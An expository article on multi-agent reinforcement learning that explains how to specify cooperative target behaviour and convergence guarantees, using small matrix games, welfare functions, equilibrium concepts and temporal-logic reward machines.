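# Specifying cooperative behaviour so that multi-agent learning provably converges to it

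## Learning agents, games and equilibria

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how several agents, such as warehouse robots, cars on a road or card-playing programs, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives, which depend partly on what the others do. Designers often want the agents to learn to cooperate in a particular way, and want proof before running the system that they will. Such proofs exist, but they rest on assumptions about the game or the learners, and without such assumptions a proof can be impossible.

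### From one learner to several

With a single agent the theory is in good shape. Its model is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the odds of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy fixes how the agent acts in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy at a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on; an agent that receives 3 at every step, with γ at 0.9, has a value of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which comes to 30. An agent that knew all the odds and rewards could compute a best policy by working backwards. A reinforcement learner does not know them and has to go by experience. In Q-learning, one of the most popular methods, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting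 as well as possible afterwards. Having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to it in s′. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, states when these estimates converge to the true values: the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and it must blend new estimates into old ones slowly enough.

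A stochastic game, which computer scientists also call a Markov game, extends this setting to several agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it by the same ingredients, except that at each step all agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their choices form the joint action, which determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Every agent has its own reward function and policy, so the value to agent i, written Vᵢ, depends on the joint policy, which is the combination of all agents' policies.

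Littman's example was a simplified version of soccer. Two players occupy a four-by-five grid, and the state records their positions and who has the ball. Each player chooses one of five actions (north, south, east, west, stand), and the two moves take effect in random order. If one player runs into the other, the player who stood still ends up with the ball. When a goal is scored, one side gains a point and the other loses one, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes earlier goals worth more.

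A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with only one state is a single payoff table that the agents face repeatedly. A policy in this sense depends only on the current state, so a designer who wants agents to react to what happened in the last round must include that information in the state.

### Three small games

Three of these one-state tables are enough to show most of what goes wrong. Agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 picks the column. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward, and the second is agent 2's.

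| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | stag | hare |
|---|---|---|
| stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Team game | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The last table shows a team game, a game in which all agents receive the same reward.

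### Why the single-agent proofs fail

The convergence proof for Q-learning depends on a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each next state. Each agent's environment includes the other agents. If they keep their policies fixed, the environment remains stationary, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that single-agent algorithms suffice. If they are learning too, their changing policies make the environment non-stationary, so the proof no longer applies.

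Suppose agent 2 in the stag hunt chooses stag with probability q. Agent 1 then earns 4q on average from stag and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from hare, so stag is better exactly when q exceeds 2/3. At q = 0.9, stag earns 3.6 and hare 2.9. If agent 2, still exploring, drifts to q = 0.5, stag earns 2 and hare 2.5. The return from agent 1's policy of hunting stag has fallen from 3.6 to 2 even though that policy hasn't changed, and agent 1's estimates still average over agent 2's earlier behaviour. If agent 1 reacts by switching to hare, it changes agent 2's environment in turn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states more generally that an agent's expected return can change while the game and its own policy stay the same, and that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms.

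Learning algorithms can work without a proof of convergence. Zhang and colleagues report that independent learners, which treat the other agents as part of the environment, may fail to converge outside a few special settings but often do well enough in practice. Some failures to converge have been proved. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a proof that policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, can fail to converge even in simple linear-quadratic games, where the state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic.

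Littman's soccer experiment shows that good practical results can be misleading. He trained two Q-learners against each other for a million steps, a procedure he described as "not mathematically justified". One of the resulting policies won 99.5% of its completed games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. He then froze that policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of about 1,200 games. The shifting environment was not the only cause, because Q-learning searches for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The first two tests did not reveal this weakness, and Littman himself attributed the success against the hand-written player to luck.

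### Nash equilibrium, and what it leaves open

A single learner has a fixed target, since every Markov decision process has at least one policy that is best from every state. Games mostly lack such a policy, because how well a policy does depends on the policies it meets. The usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. With π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i, the condition reads

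Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

and it has to hold from every state. An ε-equilibrium lets each agent gain up to a tolerance ε. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, credit Fink (1964) with the theorem that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that the agents may randomise.

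Agents may not play an equilibrium even when one exists. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a classroom game in which each student names a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone names 0. In experiments the average is around 30, so the winning number is near 20 and the students who reasoned their way to 0 lose. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the results, the numbers drift down towards the equilibrium. The general hope behind learning in games is that adaptation will lead agents to an equilibrium they do not reach by reasoning alone.

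The pure equilibria, in which neither agent randomises, are easy to find in the three tables. In each table, they are any of the four cells where neither agent could raise its own number by changing only its own action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gets 5 instead of 3. If only one agent cooperates, it can switch to defecting and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. An agent that learns to follow its own reward will therefore learn to abandon the mutual cooperation that a designer would presumably want.

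The stag hunt has two pure equilibria, one in which both agents hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. An agent that deviates alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first and from 2 to 0 in the second. Cooperation is therefore stable once the agents reach it, but so is the outcome that gives each of them half as much, and a theorem that promises "convergence to a Nash equilibrium" does not determine which one they reach. The payoffs do not obviously favour cooperation, because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, and so chooses hare.

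One might expect the team game to be free of all this, since the agents have nothing to disagree about. If a central controller chose both actions it would indeed be free of it: the controller would face four joint actions, and plain Q-learning would discover that a with a pays best. Separate learners are in a different position. If the partner plays a with probability p, then a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p, so a is better only when p exceeds 1/3. Two agents that both start out playing a less often than that will each find b more rewarding, and will pull each other to the equilibrium worth 1. Once there, an agent that tries a alone gets 0. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied Q-learning in cooperative games with this in view, asking how the structure of the game and the way agents explore affect whether they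 reach an optimal or a suboptimal equilibrium. They separated learners that ignore the other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions. The second kind of knowledge helps less than it might seem to. An agent that knows the whole table still has to guess what its partner will do. (Team games do have one great advantage, which is that the shared reward serves as a potential function, a single score that tracks every agent's incentives.)

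*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) starts from the problem that stochastic games typically have many equilibria, which differ greatly in value to the group, whichever welfare function the designer uses to measure it. Convergence to an equilibrium is therefore not enough for the paper's purposes.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium and no-regret learning

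Many learning rules have a guarantee that is weaker than Nash equilibrium but holds far more widely. It is based on coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept that allows the agents' actions to be correlated. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions such that no agent would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action while the others keep playing their part of the distribution.

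Suppose both agents in the team game watch a fair coin and play a on heads and b on tails. Their average payoff is 1.5. An agent that committed to a before the toss would match its partner half the time and average 1, and committing to b would give it 0.5. Neither commitment improves on following the coin, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although no pair of independent policies could produce it.

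In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, just as it is the only Nash equilibrium. Given any distribution over the four cells, an agent that commits to defecting gains 2 wherever both would have cooperated and 1 wherever only it would have cooperated. Elsewhere its payoff stays the same. An agent that cooperates with positive probability would therefore do better by committing to defect, so no distribution that gives cooperation positive weight is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

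An agent's regret, calculated after play, is the difference between what its best fixed strategy would have earned against the others' recorded actions and what the agent did earn. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round goes to zero as play continues. Two agents that cooperate through 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earn 300 each. Either would have earned 500 by always defecting against the other's recorded cooperation, so each has an average regret of 2 per round, and a no-regret learner cannot keep cooperating like this indefinitely. The calculation holds the partner's actions fixed, although a real partner might have stopped cooperating after the first defection. This makes regret a questionable measure for agents that respond to one another.

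If every agent's average regret goes to zero, the long-run frequencies of joint actions come to satisfy the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium, because comparing an agent's payoff with that of the best fixed action in hindsight is the same as comparing it with that of any fixed action committed to beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, no-regret learners therefore end up defecting in nearly every round. In the team game, if the partner has played a in a share p of the rounds, constant a would have earned 2p per round and constant b 1 − p, and the larger of these is never below 2/3. A no-regret learner therefore secures a long-run average of at least 2/3, a third of the 2 per round available if both agents always play a. It can get exactly 2/3: when both agents independently play a one time in three, they choose different actions in four rounds out of nine and average 2/3, and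 neither has any regret to reduce.

### Where the question came from

Shapley (1953) introduced the stochastic game in *Stochastic Games*, before the development of the single-agent model that it seems to extend. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that the two-player zero-sum version, where one side's gain is the other's loss, has an equilibrium in stationary policies. He also showed how to compute its value by assigning an estimated value to each possible next state, solving the resulting payoff table at each state, and repeating with the new values. Littman brought the model into machine learning in 1994 by building Shapley's step into Q-learning, but only for the zero-sum case, which he acknowledged leaves out cooperation. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*,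 extended Q-learning to games with arbitrary rewards. Their agents estimate the values of joint actions and update them as though everyone will play a Nash equilibrium of the current estimates. The update needs a single value for the next state, but a state that resembles the stag hunt has two equilibrium values, 4 and 2. Hu and Wellman could prove convergence only under restrictions on the payoff tables that arise during learning. In their experiments, the method converged reliably in a grid game with one set of equilibrium values and sometimes failed in another with three sets. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he had expected to have something to say about the general case by the next deadline. After writing several more papers on it, he says it is still "not really clear" that the problem can be meaningfully solved.

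## What a convergence guarantee for cooperation has to state

"Learning converges to cooperation" is too loose a claim to prove or refute. It leaves open which games and learners it covers, what counts as cooperation, and in what sense anything converges. Written out in full, a guarantee reads:

*For every game in class G, every combination of learners from class L and every starting point, play approaches the target set X, in mode M, at rate R.*

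The target set X contains the joint policies or outcomes that the designer counts as the desired cooperation. The mode M specifies what it means to approach X, for instance whether the policies themselves must converge or only their average over time. Strengthening one part of the guarantee usually means weakening another.

The widest class G in common use is all finite discounted stochastic games. For this class, D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two standard kinds of learning algorithm approach a "Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium". This is a distribution over states and joint policies such that no agent, on seeing the state, would gain by committing to one fixed action for the present step, given that everyone follows the sampled policies afterwards. Covering so wide a class weakens both the target and the mode of convergence.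 The policies need never settle, because only the long-run frequencies of states and policies approach the target set. In a game with a single state, the target reduces to ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium, so in the prisoner's dilemma the theorem guarantees mutual defection. For one of the two algorithms, the expected error falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes.

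The class L is often narrow. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, observed that most results concern self-play, in which all agents run the same learning procedure, and that most of them cover only two agents. A self-play theorem implies nothing about an agent whose partner runs a different algorithm. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the people who deploy the agents choose the algorithms, and that convergence in self-play does not settle whether one of these people could gain by choosing a different algorithm.

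Even in the team game, the outcome depends on where the agents start. Suppose each agent's initial probability of playing a is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each keeps shifting towards whichever action currently has the higher expected payoff. With probability 4/9, both start above the threshold of 1/3 and reach the equilibrium worth 2. With probability 1/9, both start below it and reach the equilibrium worth 1. Otherwise, one starts above and the other below, so they move in opposite directions at first, and the outcome depends on which crosses the threshold first. Convergence to the target can therefore be proved for starting points near it, but it does not hold for every starting point.

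Small changes in the definition of convergence can decide whether a guarantee is possible. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, compare several meanings of "converges to Nash equilibrium". The simplest requires that play from every starting point tends to some equilibrium. A stricter one also requires a score that falls at every step until play reaches an equilibrium, and the strictest adds that all equilibria are rest points and that connected equilibria have equal scores. An earlier theorem showed that no learning process can satisfy the strictest version in every game. A process that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it satisfies the other two, but this is hardly learning, because the process has to find the equilibrium before it takes its first step.

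### Targets and their value judgements

The most exact target is a single joint policy, X = {π\*}, but the designer has to know the game well enough to choose that policy in advance. A logical formula such as "both robots eventually reach the dock and never collide" is less restrictive, because every joint policy that satisfies it counts. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the agents satisfy such a formula. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a convergence theorem for a form of Nash-Q and notes that the required probabilities of success need a separate check.

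In a team game, the natural target is the set of joint policies that maximise the common return, X = argmax V(π). The agents have no conflicting interests to resolve, although the designer has already made a judgement by choosing what the team is rewarded for.

When rewards differ, the designer needs a social welfare function W, which turns the agents' returns into one score, and the target becomes

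X = argmax W(V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)), over all joint policies π.

Kiremitci and colleagues use the family W(π) = Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(Vᵢ(π)), where the weights wᵢ are positive and each gᵢ is an increasing function. With equal weights and gᵢ(x) = x, this is the sum of the returns. With the logarithm in place of gᵢ, it ranks outcomes by their product, provided that all returns are positive. The minimum, min Vᵢ(π), is another common choice. The three can disagree completely, as they do over these three possible pairs of returns:

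| Returns | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The sum counts a unit of return equally whoever receives it, so a loss to one agent is acceptable whenever it brings a larger gain to another. It also assumes that the agents' rewards are on a common scale. If the designer multiplies one agent's rewards by ten, that agent's incentives stay the same, but a different outcome may have the highest total return. The product depends on proportional changes, so halving one agent's return cancels doubling another's. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but moving the zero point can. Clifton and Riché describe a version from bargaining theory, (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂), which counts only what each side gets beyond its disagreement value dᵢ, the return it might get if the parties fail to compromise.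 The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's return, so gains to anyone else don't count. Clifton and Riché use the sum in their experiments for simplicity, but decline to argue for any particular welfare function because they consider the choice an ethical judgement for the people whom the agents represent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest sum (6), product (9) and minimum (3) of payoffs among the four cells, so the choice between these measures does not matter. It would matter if the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, because one agent exploiting the other would have the highest sum.

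A designer can also restrict the maximum to equilibria, or to ε-equilibria, which gives

X = argmax W(V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)), over joint policies π that are ε-equilibria.

Kiremitci and colleagues aim at this target, which puts stability before welfare and so rules out outcomes that are better for everyone if some agent would abandon them. In a team game, this restriction doesn't lower the best attainable total, because an agent that could raise its own return would also raise everyone else's, so every maximum is already an equilibrium. It doesn't lower the total in the stag hunt either, but in the prisoner's dilemma, with no tolerance, it lowers the total from 6 to 2. Whether that loss makes sense depends on who controls the learners. A designer who controls all of them can give each agent the total as its reward, and then no agent has a reason to defect.

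When there are several optimal joint policies, guaranteeing that each agent plays its part in one of them does not guarantee that the agents play an optimal joint policy together. D'Andrea and Light describe a game in which both agents receive 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The game has two best joint actions, and if each agent plays its part of a different one, their actions match and both receive 0. For this reason, Kiremitci and colleagues assume that the best equilibrium is unique.

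A designer can ask for only a guaranteed fraction of the maximum welfare. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a theorem that converts a welfare bound for pure equilibria into one for the average play of no-regret learners. The theorem applies only to one-shot games, and the paper lists the extension to stochastic games as an open problem. D'Andrea and Light partly address this problem by proving welfare bounds for their own equilibrium concept in stochastic games that satisfy an extra condition on payoffs, known as smoothness.

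### A tolerance that admits exploitation

A tolerance ε can bring cooperation into the target set by letting agents accept slightly less than their best response if the group does better. Kiremitci and colleagues describe the range from ε = 0 to unlimited ε as running from full non-cooperation to full cooperation, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that intermediate values can work badly.

An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If only pure policies count, as in the definition that Kiremitci and colleagues use, the target set therefore changes in two jumps:

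| Tolerance ε | Pure ε-equilibria | Best of them by total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | mutual defection | mutual defection, total 2 |
| from 1 to below 2 | mutual defection and both one-sided exploitations | one-sided exploitation, total 5 |
| 2 or more | all four cells | mutual cooperation, total 6 |

In the middle range, a learning rule that provably reaches the best ε-equilibrium also provably leads to one agent earning 5 every round and the other earning nothing. This can happen even when the proof is correct, because the fault is in the target. Replacing the sum with the product or the minimum removes the exploitation, since both score it at 0 and mutual defection at 1, but the agents then defect instead of cooperating.

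Unequal tolerances make the problem worse. Suppose agent 1 accepts a sacrifice of any size and agent 2 accepts none. Mutual cooperation is ruled out because agent 2 would gain 2 by defecting. That leaves mutual defection and the cell in which agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, which has the higher total. The more accommodating agent is therefore exploited, however large its tolerance. When the tolerances are equal and in the middle range, the two cells in which one agent exploits the other tie at a total of 5, which violates the uniqueness assumption. Giving one agent a slightly larger welfare weight breaks the tie and makes that agent the exploiter.

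Which outcomes a tolerance admits also depends on how payoffs are measured. These thresholds apply to payoffs per round. Over an infinite discounted run with γ = 0.9, an agent that defects in every round gains ten times the per-round amount, so the thresholds become 10 and 20. A designer who chose ε = 1.5 for single rounds but applied it to discounted returns would admit only mutual defection. Near a threshold, small errors in the agents' estimates can change which outcomes qualify, and Kiremitci and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a margin on both sides.

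### What it means to approach the target

Last-iterate convergence means that the distance between the policies in use and the target set X goes to zero, which is what most people would understand by "converges". A designer who plans to stop training and deploy the final policies needs this mode of convergence. It does not guarantee that the policies settle on a single point in X. If X consists of the two outcomes in which one agent exploits the other, agents that settle on one outcome earn 5 and 0 in every round, while agents that alternate between the two average 2.5 each, and play stays inside X in both cases.

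Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that a gap of this kind can be unavoidable in fictitious play, a learning rule in which each agent plays the best reply to the observed frequencies of its opponent's past actions. In zero-sum games, these frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria. But Moon shows that if a player has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of which use every action, its frequencies cannot settle on any one of those strategies, given a condition on where the frequencies start.

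Many older theorems concern only the empirical average, the frequencies with which the agents have played each action so far. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) points out that this average can converge to an equilibrium while the strategies in use cycle for ever without approaching it. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits Fudenberg and Kreps (1993) with an example in which two agents each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Both use fictitious play, with initial counts that stand for imagined past observations of the other agent. Agent 1 starts with counts of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, and agent 2 with 0.5 for a and 1 for b, so agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays b. Agent 1's counts are now 1 and 1.5, so it switches to b, while agent 2's are 1.5 and 1, so it switches to a. They keep switching like this and never choose the same action.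 Each agent's frequencies tend to one half, as in the equilibrium where both randomise evenly, but the agents get 0 in every round, while that equilibrium would give each of them 0.5 on average.

It matters here which average the theorem covers. Each agent's own frequencies converge to equilibrium, but the joint frequencies put half their weight on each of the two mismatches, and that distribution is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium. Either agent would have earned 0.5 per round by always playing a, so both have a regret of 0.5 per round. A no-regret guarantee would have ruled out this failure, which can occur even when each agent's average converges.

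Stochastic stability applies to learners that never stop exploring. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent on it at a fixed exploration rate stays positive as that rate goes to zero. This mode of convergence suits games with several equilibria because it can single one out, though it may be the wrong one. Suppose that in the stag hunt each agent plays the best reply to its partner's last ten actions and explores with a small probability η. Mutual stag hunting can break down after one agent explores by hunting hare four times, because its stag share is then 6/10, below the 2/3 needed for its partner to keep hunting stag. Leaving mutual hare hunting takes at least seven exploratory stag choices. For small η, the first event has probability of order η⁴ and the second of order η⁷ at most, so as η shrinks the agents spend nearly all their time hunting hare. *When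 Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* contains a general theorem that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the stag hunt is the one that suits an agent with no idea what its partner will do. Stochastic stability also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and the wait for a rare run of exploratory moves can be enormous.

A high-probability finite-time bound sets a deadline by guaranteeing that after T rounds, play is within a stated distance of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. *ALIGN* (2026), which studies language-model agents that propose answers to a principal, proves that after any number of rounds, the agents' average policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. Because this bound applies to average policies, it does not rule out cycling.

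A regret bound measures accumulated loss. Kiremitci and colleagues compare the welfare of actual play with that of the best ε-equilibrium:

R(T) = T · W(π\*) − [W(π₀) + W(π₁) + … + W(π_{T−1})],

where π\* is that equilibrium and πₜ the joint policy at time t. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall goes to zero. For a learning rule in which the agents exchange one-bit signals, they prove that the expected regret is at most C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃ηT, where η is the rate of exploration within a trial of a joint policy. They describe the regret as logarithmic up to approximation terms, and the last term is such an approximation. It arises because the agents assess each joint policy while everyone explores a little, so they identify the best equilibrium of a slightly distorted game. With a fixed η this term eventually dominates. If C₃η were 0.01, it would reach 10,000 after a million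 rounds, when log T is only about 14.

This welfare regret differs from the individual regret of a no-regret learner, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two conflict. With a tolerance of 2 or more, agents that always cooperate have no welfare regret but an individual regret of 2 per round, while agents that always defect have no individual regret but a welfare regret of 4 per round. Welfare regret can also be negative. With a tolerance below 1, the target is mutual defection, and agents that cooperate exceed its welfare by 4 per round. Low welfare regret therefore shows that the group did at least about as well as the target, but not that it behaved similarly.

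### The debate over what learning should aim at

In the early 2000s, Bowling and Veloso proposed two properties that a multi-agent learning algorithm should have. It should always converge to a stationary policy, which chooses from the same distribution in every round, and if the other agents become stationary, it should converge to a best reply. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that these criteria apply only in the limit and concern how an agent plays rather than what it earns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) each earn 3 per round, though tit-for-tat is not a stationary policy and each would earn only 1 in the single round's only equilibrium. Powers and Shoham also rejected no-regret learning as a standard because it requires defection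 even against tit-for-tat.

Their own criteria set minimum payoffs that the learner has to reach, to within a small error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Against a chosen class of opponents, it has to earn as much as a best reply would. Against any other opponent, it has to earn what it could secure against the worst opponent. In self-play, it has to earn at least its lowest payoff among the Nash equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. It has to reach these payoffs in time at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Their algorithm takes stationary opponents as the chosen class and needs time proportional to 1/ε³ and 1/δ.

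The self-play criterion ensures cooperation in two of the three small games. It requires a payoff of about 4 per agent in the stag hunt and about 2 in the team game, because the other equilibrium in each game is worse for both agents. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so a payoff of 1 satisfies the criterion. Powers and Shoham found a related limit in a tournament over a large collection of games. Their algorithm earned the most against every opponent except itself. In self-play it came a close second to Hyper-Q, which occasionally settled on outcomes with high social welfare that their algorithm does not consider.

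Shoham and colleagues widened the criticism to the whole field. They argued that defining a learning rule and then checking whether it converges to a Nash equilibrium is not well motivated in itself, and illustrated this with the following game:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row agent gets a higher payoff from down than from up, whatever its partner plays. But if it keeps playing down, an attentive partner learns to play left, and the row agent gets 2 and the partner 1, whereas if it keeps playing up, the partner learns to play right, and they get 3 and 2. The row agent therefore does better by teaching its partner than by learning its own best reply, yet this outcome would be a failure under an analysis that defines success as convergence to equilibrium.

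Shoham and colleagues distinguished five aims that researchers had tended to conflate: computing equilibria, describing how people and other natural agents learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another, designing teams that learn to cooperate, and designing a single agent that earns a high reward among others. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 with several replies. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised its account of the field but considered multi-agent learning broader than game theory can usefully frame. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agreed with much of the article but found the field's central concerns rather narrow compared with the variety of work Shoham and colleagues had identified.

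The fourth aim is closest to that of a designer who wants guaranteed cooperation. Shoham and colleagues saw little use for equilibrium analysis there, because the agents in such a team cannot depart from the algorithm they are given. They proposed judging a method by the value of the joint policy it reaches and by the computation, communication and time it needs. That standard fits robots under one owner. If the agents belong to different people, each owner can install another algorithm, and the learning rules become strategies in a larger game.

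## Team tasks written in temporal logic and automata

A designer who controls every agent can choose a team task as the target, such as opening a door and then driving through it. Rewards for such tasks are hard to write by hand, because whether an action is right can depend on what happened many steps earlier. The designer can instead write the task as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events. A program then translates the formula into an automaton and the automaton into a reward.

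### A task as a formula

The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes infinite sequences of steps. A formula combines plain statements about a single step, such as "robot 1 is holding its button", with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time:

- G φ ("always φ") is true if φ holds at every step from now on.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that.

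*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives LTL formulas for some standard control problems. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a goal is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G up.

Suppose that two robots must each hold a button before a third passes through a door. Let h₁ and h₂ stand for "robot 1 is holding its button" and "robot 2 is holding its button", and d for "robot 3 is in the doorway". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the task is

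(¬d U (h₁ ∧ h₂)) ∧ F d.

This formula requires robot 3 to stay out of the doorway until robots 1 and 2 are holding their buttons at the same time, and to go through eventually. Robots 1 and 2 may then let go, so the formula suits a door that stays open once opened. If the door closes when a robot lets go, the English word "before" still fits the task, but the designer needs G(d → (h₁ ∧ h₂)) ∧ F d instead, which requires both robots to be holding their buttons whenever robot 3 is in the doorway.

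### From the formula to a reward

The robots' positions don't show whether both buttons were down earlier, so the same move by robot 3 can be right or wrong in the same position. A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite automaton that tracks progress on the task and pays reward according to its current state and the latest event. For the door that stays open, and with one robot's event per step, it looks like this:

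| State | Situation | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | nobody is holding a button | robot 1 presses: u₁; robot 2 presses: u₂; robot 3 passes: error |
| u₁ | only robot 1 is holding | robot 1 lets go: u₀; robot 2 presses: u₃; robot 3 passes: error |
| u₂ | only robot 2 is holding | robot 2 lets go: u₀; robot 1 presses: u₃; robot 3 passes: error |
| u₃ | the door has opened | robot 3 passes: done, with a reward of 1 |
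| done | the team has finished | none |
| error | robot 3 passed too early | none |

All other events leave the machine's state unchanged and give no reward. If the agents' state includes the machine's state as well as their positions, the reward no longer depends on the past, and ordinary learning algorithms apply. However, this makes the game larger. With 100 possible positions per robot, there are 100³ × 6 combinations, or six million.

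### One machine per robot

A robot that learned its part alone would face only a few hundred combinations, and no other learner would be changing its environment. Neary and colleagues proposed a way to arrange this in 2021. Each robot observes only some of the events, and merging the states of the team machine that it cannot tell apart gives it a machine of its own. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method.

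Suppose that all three robots notice when the door opens, but otherwise each observes only its own actions.

| Robot | Its machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | idle; after pressing, holding; after letting go, idle again; when the door opens, done, with a reward of 1 |
| 2 | the same, for its own button |
| 3 | waiting; when the door opens, clear to pass; after passing, done, with a reward of 1; if it passes while waiting, error |

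Robots 1 and 2 finish when the door opens, because they cannot observe what robot 3 does afterwards.

The local tasks are together equivalent to the team task if the local machines, run in parallel on the events their own robots observe, behave exactly as the team machine does. Computer scientists call this bisimulation equivalence. The combined machines give a reward of 1 when the last of them reaches "done". In the correct order, robots 1 and 2 finish when the door opens and robot 3 finishes when it passes, so the reward comes at the same moment as in the team machine. If robot 3 passes too early, its machine goes to "error" and the combined machines never give the reward, and neither does the team machine.

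The local machines match the team machine only if robot 3 can detect the door. Without that signal, the states "waiting" and "clear to pass" merge, and robot 3's machine rewards it for passing at any time. Robot 3 could then drive through before the others press their buttons. All three local machines would reach "done" while the team machine was in "error", and a robot trained on this local machine would learn to drive straight through.

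A robot training alone needs some stand-in for the other robots, because the door would never open without them. Varricchione and colleagues define each robot's training environment by averaging the joint transition probabilities over everything the other robots might be doing, weighting every possibility equally. This average stays the same throughout training, so the environment is stationary. But it differs from the one the robots will eventually work in, where their partners go to the buttons on purpose.

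### Generating the machines automatically

Varricchione and colleagues generate the team machine from a formula and an abstract model of the environment, whereas Neary and colleagues needed a person to write it. The model lists high-level states ("the yellow button is down"), high-level actions ("press green") and the facts that each agent can observe. The formula is in alternating-time temporal logic, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the group A has a strategy that guarantees φ. They use a small fragment of this logic, in which A is always the whole team and each formula contains a single condition of the form "next", "always" or "until". This fragment cannot express tasks such as "reach φ infinitely often".

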